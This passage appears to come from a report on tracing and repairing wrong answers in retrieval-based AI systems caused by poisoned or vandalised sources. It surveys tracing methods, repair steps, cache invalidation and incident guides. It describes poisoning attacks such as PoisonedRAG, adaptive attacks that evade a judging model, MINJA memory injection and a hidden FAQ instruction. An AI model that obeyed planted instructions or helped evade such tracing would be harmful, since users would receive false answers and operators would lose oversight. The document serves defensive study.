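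Some wrong answers result from combining two passages. For example, one page might correctly state that the museum opened the year after the harbour fire, while a vandal has changed the date of the fire on another page. A model that combines them gives a wrong opening year that neither page contains. To identify such cases, Dahal and Xiong ask the model the question with both passages, with each alone, and with neither. If the false answer appears only with both, it depends on the combination.

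Someone also has to judge whether each new answer is still wrong, and searching for the false year isn't reliable. A search for 1926 would wrongly flag a reply saying that Wikipedia's date of 1926 looks wrong. Dahal and Xiong checked 20 answers in which the attacker's false claim had appeared only after they switched on a defence. In 14 of them, the model mentioned the claim while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it.

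Cui and Liu extend the removal test to find which words within a passage caused the wrong answer. Their program, RAGCharacter, first hides the text that matches the wrong answer and runs the question again. If the error persists, it hides whole passages, then sentences, then phrases, and keeps whichever deletion weakens the error most. It then halves the phrase repeatedly to find the shortest part responsible. In the museum's article, it might narrow the problem to "1926" and exclude the ticket price. Cui and Liu acknowledge that the program works best when the page states the wrong answer outright. It would therefore have more trouble with the harbour fire.

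### RAGForensics

Without a log, an operator has to search the stored texts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present RAGForensics, which starts from a user's report. Its inputs are the question, the wrong answer and the operator's database. It can use a commercial language model without access to the model's internal workings. For each report, it takes these steps:

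1. It retrieves the five texts closest to the question.
2. It shows a language model the question, the wrong answer and one of the texts, and asks whether the text tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. The model explains its decision briefly and replies yes or no.
3. It sets aside every text that gets a yes and retrieves five more from the rest of the database.
4. It stops once five texts have received a no.

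RAGForensics doesn't give each text a numerical score. Its goal is to find a set of texts whose removal makes this fraction as small as possible:

remaining error = reported questions that still get the reported wrong answer ÷ all reported questions

The main test case was PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds invented texts to a database so that the system gives a chosen false answer to a chosen question. The team used two versions of it and a third attack that plants instructions for the model. Each attack added five texts per question, enough to fill all five places in the search results.

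The questions came from three public collections. Natural Questions has real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia, HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, and MS MARCO pairs Bing searches with web pages. The team traced 50 wrong answers for each combination of attack and collection. RAGForensics missed at most 3.2 percent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of the clean ones. It examines at least five clean texts per report, so at the worst rate it would wrongly flag about one text for every seven reports.

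The team then tested RAGForensics against an attacker who knew how it worked and wrote planted texts to look harmless to the model judging them. In the worst cases, RAGForensics missed 4.7 percent of planted texts and flagged 4.3 percent of innocent ones, only slightly more than before.

### RAGOrigin

*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a second method, RAGOrigin, from largely the same team. RAGOrigin takes the same inputs but compares candidate texts with each other instead of judging each one separately.

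To choose the candidates, RAGOrigin ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five. It gives the model one group at a time, starting with the most similar, and checks whether the model repeats the wrong answer. It stops when half the groups tried have failed to reproduce the error. If the first group produces "1926" and the second doesn't, the search ends with ten candidates. If an attack's 20 planted texts filled the first four groups, the search would continue through the eighth.

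RAGOrigin then gives each candidate text a responsibility score R:

R = (z(S) + z(Q) + z(A)) / 3

- **S** is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question.
- **Q** measures how well the text predicts the question. It is the average log probability that a small language model assigns to the question's words after reading the text.
- **A** measures how strongly the text leads to the wrong answer. It is the same average for the words of that answer, after the model has read the text and the question.

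The function z puts the three measures on the same scale by subtracting each measure's average across all candidates and dividing by its standard deviation, so a result of 2 means two standard deviations above average. A clustering program then splits the candidates into two groups by R, and RAGOrigin identifies the group with the higher average R as the source of the wrong answer.

The main tests covered nine attacks on five question collections, with 100 wrong answers for each combination. Four of the attacks tried to make the system refuse to answer. In these four, RAGForensics missed 54 to 87 percent of the planted texts on Natural Questions and HotpotQA because instructions in the texts misled the model judging them. RAGOrigin missed almost none. It also performed well on a combined database of 16.7 million texts.

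For each report, RAGOrigin took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors, and the commercial model it used cost no more than $0.0004. The RAGOrigin team reports similar time and cost for RAGForensics. However, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measured 5 to 17 seconds per question running RAGForensics on three small models. Either method would be practical for a few hundred reports a day.

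| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests | 3 attacks, 3 question collections | 9 attacks, 5 question collections |
| Planted texts missed | 3.2% or less | 1% or less |
| Innocent texts flagged | 2.7% or less | 3% or less |
| Missed when the attacker adapts | 4.7% or less | Almost none, on Natural Questions |
| Innocent texts flagged when the attacker adapts | 4.3% or less | 4% or less, on Natural Questions |

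These figures come from each method's own paper, and the two sets of attacks differ.

Both methods assume that the user's report is honest. RAGForensics instructs its judging model to ignore the truth, so if a user falsely reported 1962 as wrong, the model would flag the texts that correctly give that year. For RAGOrigin, *Who Taught the Lie?* recommends that a person check for false reports.

### Tests and attacks from 2026

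Other researchers have since tested both methods. In Chen and colleagues' trial, RAGForensics detected 85 to 99 percent of PoisonedRAG attacks, depending on the model and the set of questions. These results are slightly worse than the original ones, but the trial used much smaller models.

Cui and Liu measured how precisely each method finds the false words. On Natural Questions, 93 to 98 percent of the characters that RAGForensics and RAGOrigin flagged were not part of the false text. Both methods flag whole passages, and the false claim may be only a few words long. Cui and Liu then added a step to each that picks out a short piece of text. This made them more precise, but still much less so than RAGCharacter, whose share of wrongly flagged characters averaged between 0.3 and 13 percent.

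The same study suggests that some newer models give attackers fewer false answers to exploit. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini declined to answer 88 to 97 percent of the attacked questions. Users may be less likely to report a missing answer as an error than a false one.

PoisonedRAG has also become an easier test than it looks. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that one version's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 73 percent to between 32 and 35 percent when a second model re-sorted the search results by relevance, as many working systems do. This re-sorting probably wouldn't filter out a vandalised encyclopedia article.

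### When the error is one edit to a good page

The attacks in these tests add several false texts and usually leave the correct ones in place. A vandal who changes 1962 to 1926 on an existing page instead replaces the right answer with a wrong one.

Two published tests come closer to vandalism. *Who Taught the Lie?* includes a test that assumes the attacker has also deleted every text with the correct answer. RAGOrigin still missed no more than 2 percent of the planted texts and flagged almost no others, but the planted texts were still several texts written for the attack. *ReliabilityRAG*, which tests a defence and not a tracing method, replaces an entire retrieved document with false text repeated up to ten times, whereas a real vandal may change two digits.

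The yes-or-no question in RAGForensics should still work on a single edited page. If the museum's article gives 1926, a language model can easily detect that the article supports that answer. RAGForensics would flag the article, clear the other four texts, retrieve one more and stop. It would also flag a travel blog that had copied the wrong year, which is useful because the blog could cause the same error later.

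RAGOrigin's scoring is less suitable. Planted texts stand out partly because their authors write them to match a particular question. The museum's article matches the question because it is about the museum, and so does an honest page about the museum. Here is an invented example with ten candidates, in which the first three columns of numbers are already on the common scale:

| Text | S | Q | A | R |
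|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalised Wikipedia passage (1926) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Museum's own website (1962) | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Each of eight unrelated texts | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The vandalised passage gets the highest score, as it should. But the best split into two groups puts the museum's website with it, because 1.2 is closer to 2.3 than to −0.4. RAGOrigin would then flag a correct page as a cause of the wrong answer. The clustering step also always produces two groups, so it flags at least one text even when none of them caused the wrong answer. An operator would do better here to rank the texts by score and have a person check the top few.

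TRACE, another 2026 method, is an even poorer fit. Chen and colleagues designed it to look for influential words that recur across several retrieved texts, so a wrong year on one page would probably not trigger it, but genuine passages that agree with each other can. TRACE raised false alarms for 13 percent of ordinary questions, and for 39 percent in a small test where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer.

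RAGForensics and RAGOrigin can fail once a page has been repaired, because both search the database as it stands at the time of the investigation. If a volunteer has restored 1962 and the operator has updated its index, there may be no stored text that supports 1926, even though the answer cache still returns it. *Who Taught the Lie?* tested RAGOrigin on a database that had changed since the wrong answer, but the change only added ten texts per question and left the planted ones in place. To trace an error that is no longer in the source, the operator needs the logged passage or a revision number to retrieve the old text.

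### Comparing the page with an earlier revision

The operator can also use the revision number to compare the revision behind the wrong answer with the last accepted version of the page, which neither method does. In the museum example, the only difference might be that 1962 became 1926, so the comparison would identify the false date without a language model. The page history also shows the time of the edit and the account that made it.

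The operator can then put the earlier text into the saved prompt and run the question again. If the answer changes to 1962, the edit very probably caused the error. Deleting the passage is less informative, because the model might output "I don't know", which would show only that the answer depended on the passage.

The same substitution can sort all four answers from the log search:

| Answer number | With the vandalised text | With the earlier text | Affected by the edit? |
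|---|---|---|---|
| 58213 | 1926 | 1962 | Yes |
| 58240 | £9 | £9 | No |
| 58262 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 58301 | 1962 | 1962 | No |

Software can do this for thousands of answers, and staff need to look only at those that change. It also works for the harbour fire, where restoring the correct date would change the museum's opening year in the answer. But the saved prompt keeps the other passages fixed, so the test doesn't show what a new search would retrieve after the repair.

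Comparing revisions doesn't help if the page has been wrong since it was created, because every earlier revision contains the same error. It may also be impossible for a news site or company handbook that doesn't keep old versions, unless the operator has saved copies. In those cases the yes-or-no search can still find the texts that support the answer, but someone then has to check them against an independent source.

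Sometimes no stored text is responsible, because the model learned the error in training. *Who Taught the Lie?* proposes asking the model the same question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the method attributes the error to the model. This test correctly identified 97 percent of the errors that had occurred without an attack. It could miss an old hoax, because the model may have learned the false statement from the same page that the system now retrieves. The operator should still check the page, even when the model gives the wrong answer without it.

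## Restoring correct data and removing leftover copies

Once staff know which revision caused a wrong answer, they can repair the operator's own copies of that revision. They need to do this in the right order, because an unrepaired copy can put the error back into a repaired one.

### The repair sequence

Suppose the operator has traced the museum's wrong opening year, 1926, to revision 7712 of its Wikipedia article and is suppressing that claim. Staff first save a copy of the index and logs, because the repair will overwrite the evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project, recommends making such copies before containment begins. The repair then has six steps:

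1. Stop ingestion of the museum's page. Otherwise, an update job that has already downloaded the vandalised revision could write 1926 over the repair.
2. Restore the last known good version of the text. If staff rebuilt the index before doing this, they would rebuild it from the bad text.
3. Rebuild the page's index entries. The system splits the restored text into passages, computes new embeddings and removes the old entries.
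4. Delete the answers that depended on the bad revision. If staff did this before step 3, the next person to ask would get a new answer based on the old passage, and the system would cache 1926 again.
5. Retest, with the answer cache on and off.
6. Resume ingestion and lift the suppression, after checking that the current Wikipedia article is correct. If it still reads 1926, the first update would undo the repair.

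A slow answer can still put 1926 back in the cache if the system retrieves the old passage just before step 3 and finishes writing just after step 4. Staff can run the deletion again a few minutes later, or the cache can check which version of the source each answer used before reusing that answer.

The operator can start restoring data before it finishes investigating. The NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues allows recovery to begin during the response, so staff could repair the museum's page while they are still checking the vandal's other edits.

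### Restoring a snapshot or reverting one record

A snapshot is a saved copy of the whole database at one moment. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to consider speed, precision and reliability when choosing between restoring everything and restoring only the affected files.

Suppose staff discover a false fact at 16:00 and the last snapshot without it dates from 10:00. In those six hours, the system received the false fact and 400 true updates.

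| | Restore the 10:00 snapshot | Revert one record |
|---|---|---|
| Known false facts removed | 1 | 1 |
| True updates lost | 400 | 0 |
| Undiscovered errors from those six hours | Removed | Still there |
| What staff need to know | A time before the error arrived | The exact record and its last good version |

Even if only one in ten of the 400 updates affects an answer, because many are spelling corrections, the rollback makes 40 answers wrong to correct one. Staff who know which record is bad should therefore revert only that record and keep later correct changes to the same page, such as a new ticket price.

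Restoring a snapshot makes more sense when a hijacked account or a software fault has changed more records than staff can list. The operator can still save most of the correct updates made since the snapshot by restoring it to a separate copy, screening and reapplying the updates there, and switching users to that copy. The operator has to reapply related changes together, as in Facebook's map groups.

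Update software usually keeps a bookmark of the last change it processed. If the bookmark is still at 16:00 after a rollback, the software won't fetch the 400 lost updates, and some pages could stay out of date until somebody edits them again. Moving the bookmark back to 10:00 solves this, but the software may then process the false revision again, so staff also need to tell the software to skip that revision.

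The snapshot must also be older than the error. The word "Nazism" stayed in the California Republicans' article for a week, so a snapshot taken six hours before the word was discovered would have contained it too.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Operators rarely publish rollback timings. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, published its timings after a faulty data file caused an outage on 18 November 2025.

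The file listed the features, or traits, that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot. Cloudflare generated a new version every five minutes from a database and sent it to its whole network. A change to the database's permissions filled the file with duplicate rows. The file then exceeded the 200-feature limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed.

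| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic starts to fail (the post's introduction gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:37 | Engineers focus on restoring an earlier file |
| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out and finish testing an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is in place worldwide, and most services recover |
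| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Engineers took more than two hours to identify the cause, six minutes to deploy the tested file, and another 2 hours and 36 minutes to restart services and handle the extra load. Diagnosis was slow partly because the permissions change was reaching the database in stages, so each run could produce a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Ingestion has to stop first because a bad file could have replaced a good one within five minutes.

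After the fix, a backlog of people trying to log in overloaded Cloudflare's customer dashboard until about 15:30. An AI operator that empties its whole answer cache could cause a similar surge, because every question would need a new answer from the model. Deleting only the answers that relied on the corrupted data avoids this.

A false fact is harder to detect than a file that causes errors, and its correction is harder to confirm. Cloudflare's bad file caused visible failures that a test caught within minutes, and engineers could tell that the old file worked because the errors stopped. A system that gives the wrong opening year still runs normally, so someone has to check that the restored year is true.

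Some of Cloudflare's customers did have a problem more like a false fact. They were on an older version of Cloudflare's software, where the bad file caused no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real people.

### Why deleted text can linger in a vector index

In a common design, a vector index links each passage's embedding to several of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the closest match to the question. Removing an entry outright could break the route to others, so many databases mark it as deleted and leave it out of search results. A later clean-up rewrites the files or rebuilds the links without it.

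Until then, the deleted text may still be on disk, but an ordinary search shouldn't return it. That is usually good enough for a wrong date. Users are more likely to see the error again because of a copy that nobody marked.

For example, restoring an article can leave old passages behind. Suppose the vandalised article filled six passages, which the software numbered 1 to 6, and the restored article fills five. If the software only overwrites each old passage with the new one of the same number, passage 6 remains, and it might contain the vandal's sentence calling the museum "nearly a century old".

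Large services also run several copies of an index on different servers, and a deletion may reach some later than others. One user could then get 1962 while another gets 1926, and a single test might reach only a repaired server. The error will also return if the operator rebuilds the index from the original download or if staff restore an old backup.

To avoid these problems, the operator can label every passage with its page and revision. The software then deletes everything labelled with the museum's page before adding the restored text. Afterwards, staff query every server for passages from revisions 7712 and 7715, the two that contained the wrong year, and should find none. An ordinary search is a weaker test because it returns only the few closest passages.

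The Coalition for Secure AI has a similar procedure for poisoned retrieval systems. The operator removes the suspicious item from the index, a person reviews and corrects it, and software computes new embeddings and refreshes the index. The Coalition designed the procedure for misleading tags attached to items, but it would also work for a vandalised page. It doesn't include deleting answers the system has already cached.

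### FinCacheServe

Zeng and Jin's *FinCacheServe* (July 2026), designed for questions about company financial filings, makes that deletion automatic. FreshCache estimates whether a page has probably changed, whereas FinCacheServe acts on known changes to documents.

With each answer, FinCacheServe stores:

- the company, reporting period, type of document and kind of analysis in the question
- the version of every source document
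- a hash of the passages behind the answer, and another of any calculations
- the model and its settings

The software also keeps a reverse index of the answers that depend on each document. When a filing changes, it records the new version, looks up the dependent answers and invalidates them before any later request can reuse them. Before reusing an answer, it also checks the stored details and calls the model if anything doesn't match.

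In the museum example, every answer based on revision 7712 would become invalid when the repaired revision, 7719, arrived. That includes the correct answer about the ticket price, which would require one extra call to the model to replace. Checking answers when they are reused would also catch a slow answer that reached the cache after the deletion.

Zeng and Jin tested the system on filings from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, using Qwen2.5 models. In the main test of 2,230 requests, it reused answers for 53 percent and gave no stale ones. But this was a weak test of freshness, since a cache with fixed lifetimes gave only one stale answer. A later test with 544 requests and a larger model included more updates:

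| System | Requests answered from the cache | Stale answers |
|---|---|---|
| FinCacheServe | 53% | 0 |
| Similar questions, with a check of document versions | 39% | 0 |
| Identical questions, deleted when a document changes | 3% | 0 |
| FinCacheServe without invalidation | 53% | 126 |
| Similar questions, with no freshness check | 51% | 134 |
| Fixed lifetimes | 9% | 126 |

Operators may need to clear the cache of search results as well as the answer cache. In the last row, the fixed-lifetime system reused only about 50 answers but gave 126 stale ones. The rest were probably new answers that the model wrote using outdated passages from the search cache.

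The team also tested 2,376 questions that closely resembled stored ones, most of which differed in an important detail such as the company or reporting period. The cache that checked similarity and document versions reused an answer in 87 percent of the cases where it should not have. FinCacheServe never did, which is unsurprising because the test varied the same details that FinCacheServe checks.

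Invalidation was fast. In a disk-based database of 100,000 answers, with 16 depending on each document, 95 percent of updates took 63 milliseconds or less. The tests didn't cover a cache spread across several servers or regions, which Zeng and Jin say needs more engineering work.

Like FreshCache, FinCacheServe doesn't check whether a document is true. It speeds up recovery, but the operator still needs screening or a hold to keep bad revisions out.

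### Retesting more than the reported question

If staff test only the question a user reported, they may miss the same fault elsewhere. In October 2024, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found this with Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) explains that Alexa had been giving false answers on subjects such as MPs' expenses and the Northern Lights, apparently based on Full Fact's own articles. Amazon said it was working on the problem, and Alexa stopped making those errors.

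Full Fact then asked different questions on 23 October, and Alexa gave five false answers that it attributed to other fact-checkers. For example, it said that Australia would have to pay the World Health Organization more than $5 billion a year, a claim that the Australian Associated Press had debunked. The next day, Alexa no longer gave those five answers.

The tests also found two false or misleading answers attributed to other websites. On 28 October, Alexa still wrongly said that the American scientist Anthony Fauci had been married to Ghislaine Maxwell's sister. When asked the other question, about Apple and the messaging app Telegram, it now said it didn't know. Many of Full Fact's questions produced no error, but the article doesn't give the total, so the tests don't provide an error rate.

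Amazon explained that its system had taken statements "out of context" from fact-checkers' articles that repeat false claims to debunk them. Nobody had vandalised the articles. Correcting one answer doesn't change how the software processes the next fact-check, so the same fault kept recurring in answers to new questions.

For the museum, a good retest would include:

- the reported question in several wordings and languages
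- questions that depend on the date, such as whether the museum is older than the 1950 lighthouse
- questions about other pages that the same account edited
- questions that the repair shouldn't affect, such as the ticket price

The last group would show whether the repair removed true information. Staff should run each question several times, in case some servers still have the old index.

### Copies the operator may not reach

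Even a complete repair of the operator's own systems can leave the false statement in other places.

| Where the copy is | What the operator can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A user's device | Send an update that replaces stored answers | Copies on devices that are offline, and screenshots |
| A past conversation | Add a correction, or remove the passage | Text that the user has copied elsewhere |
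| An assistant's saved memory | Delete or correct entries based on the bad revision | Entries with no record of their source |
| Another website | Ask the owner to correct it | Whatever the owner doesn't change |

In 2018, Mapbox warned that a vandalised map label might remain on users' devices after the company had fixed the map.

Someone who returns to last week's conversation to plan a museum visit could get the wrong year, 1926, again because the old passage is still in it. The Coalition for Secure AI lists resetting memory and purging conversation history among its containment measures, but deleting a user's whole conversation over one wrong year would be excessive. A short correction would usually be enough.

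Saved memory can carry an error into new conversations. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an attack called MINJA, in which an attacker uses ordinary questions to make an AI agent store false reasoning. In one test, a medical agent later retrieved this reasoning and based a treatment recommendation on it. An assistant that had noted "opened in 1926" while helping someone write a guidebook could likewise repeat the error later. The coalition recommends deleting or relabelling the bad entries, but staff can find them only if the assistant recorded where each one came from.

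Copies on other websites are the hardest to correct. The 2005 hoax about the journalist John Seigenthaler stayed on Answers.com and Reference.com for three weeks after Wikipedia corrected it. Both sites had their own copies, which Wikipedia's volunteers couldn't edit.

An AI operator has the same difficulty with a travel blog that has copied its system's wrong answer. It can ask the blogger to correct the post and, in the meantime, keep the post out of its own index. Otherwise, the system might later retrieve the post and treat it as support for 1926.

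A person harmed by a false statement may have a legal right to a correction. onyxdigital points to Article 16 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and section 24 of South Africa's equivalent, POPIA, but found no case that tested the South African provision against a search engine's information panel. These rights cover personal information, so they wouldn't help a museum.

### Telling users and recording the incident

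Nelson and colleagues recommend public updates that explain how the organisation is recovering and how it will prevent a recurrence. An AI operator whose answer logs identify users can also contact the people who received a wrong answer. For example, it could notify users who got the wrong opening year but not those who asked only about tickets.

Public corrections need careful wording, because the Alexa errors came from pages that repeated false claims to correct them. "The museum opened in 1962" is safer than "The museum did not open in 1926", which could cause the same kind of error. Similarly, the onyxdigital essay does not name a second AI executive whom Google reportedly showed as dead, to avoid putting the name beside a false claim of death. A private notice can state the wrong year, which helps the user find it in anything they have written.

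The operator should also leave a visible record of the correction. In an earlier version of the essay, the onyxdigital writer had accepted a false report that the second executive's biography was vandalized. The writer later corrected the passage and explained the mistake instead of quietly deleting the passage.

Nelson and colleagues call for an internal after-action report covering the incident, the response and the lessons learned. For a corrupted source, the report should list the bad revisions, the number of wrong answers, and when each copy went wrong and was repaired. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that operators should keep the model's original output, because the same question may not produce the same answer again.

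Public records can be much less detailed. The AI Incident Database entry for DuckDuckGo's rabies answer lists the systems and people involved, links to three reports and summarises the company's response. It gives one incident date, 25 June 2026, but not the times when the false answer appeared and disappeared, so readers can't use it to work out how long the answer was visible.

### What published guidance covers

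Nelson and colleagues leave detailed instructions out of their NIST guide because methods change too often and vary too much for one publication. The Coalition for Secure AI calls the guide "especially applicable" to AI systems, including the abuse of retrieval. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, objects that the guide wasn't written for AI or for systems that depend on outside data. Both views are reasonable, because the general order of containment, repair and checking works for a wrong museum date, but an operator still has to work out how to clear an index and an answer cache.

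OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from a software security organisation, is written for security staff who may know little about generative AI. It describes how an attacker can poison the outside sources that a retrieval-based system uses. But its recovery advice is mostly about the model, with steps such as validating it and testing its resistance to further attacks. The steps don't include restoring the source text or deleting cached answers, so a system could still give 1926 after its operator had followed them all.

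OWASP defines an AI incident more broadly than NIST does. Its definition includes any AI behaviour that leads to unintended or harmful results, so it would cover an answer based on an honest editing mistake.

The AI Safety Institute gives an invented example of a corrupted source. An attacker hides an instruction in a company's list of frequently asked questions, and its call-centre AI starts telling customers that all returns are free. In the bad version, the company can't find the cause and suspends its AI. In the good version, monitoring catches the change and the system switches to a backup list. The institute doesn't explain in this example how the company knows that the backup is correct and up to date.

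Of these guides, the Coalition for Secure AI's has the most usable procedure for repairing an index, but it goes straight from rebuilding the index to logging the incident, without the testing recommended elsewhere in the framework. It is also written for cases where the operator's own team can correct the bad item. When the error is on Wikipedia, the operator needs to add a check that the article is correct before resuming ingestion.
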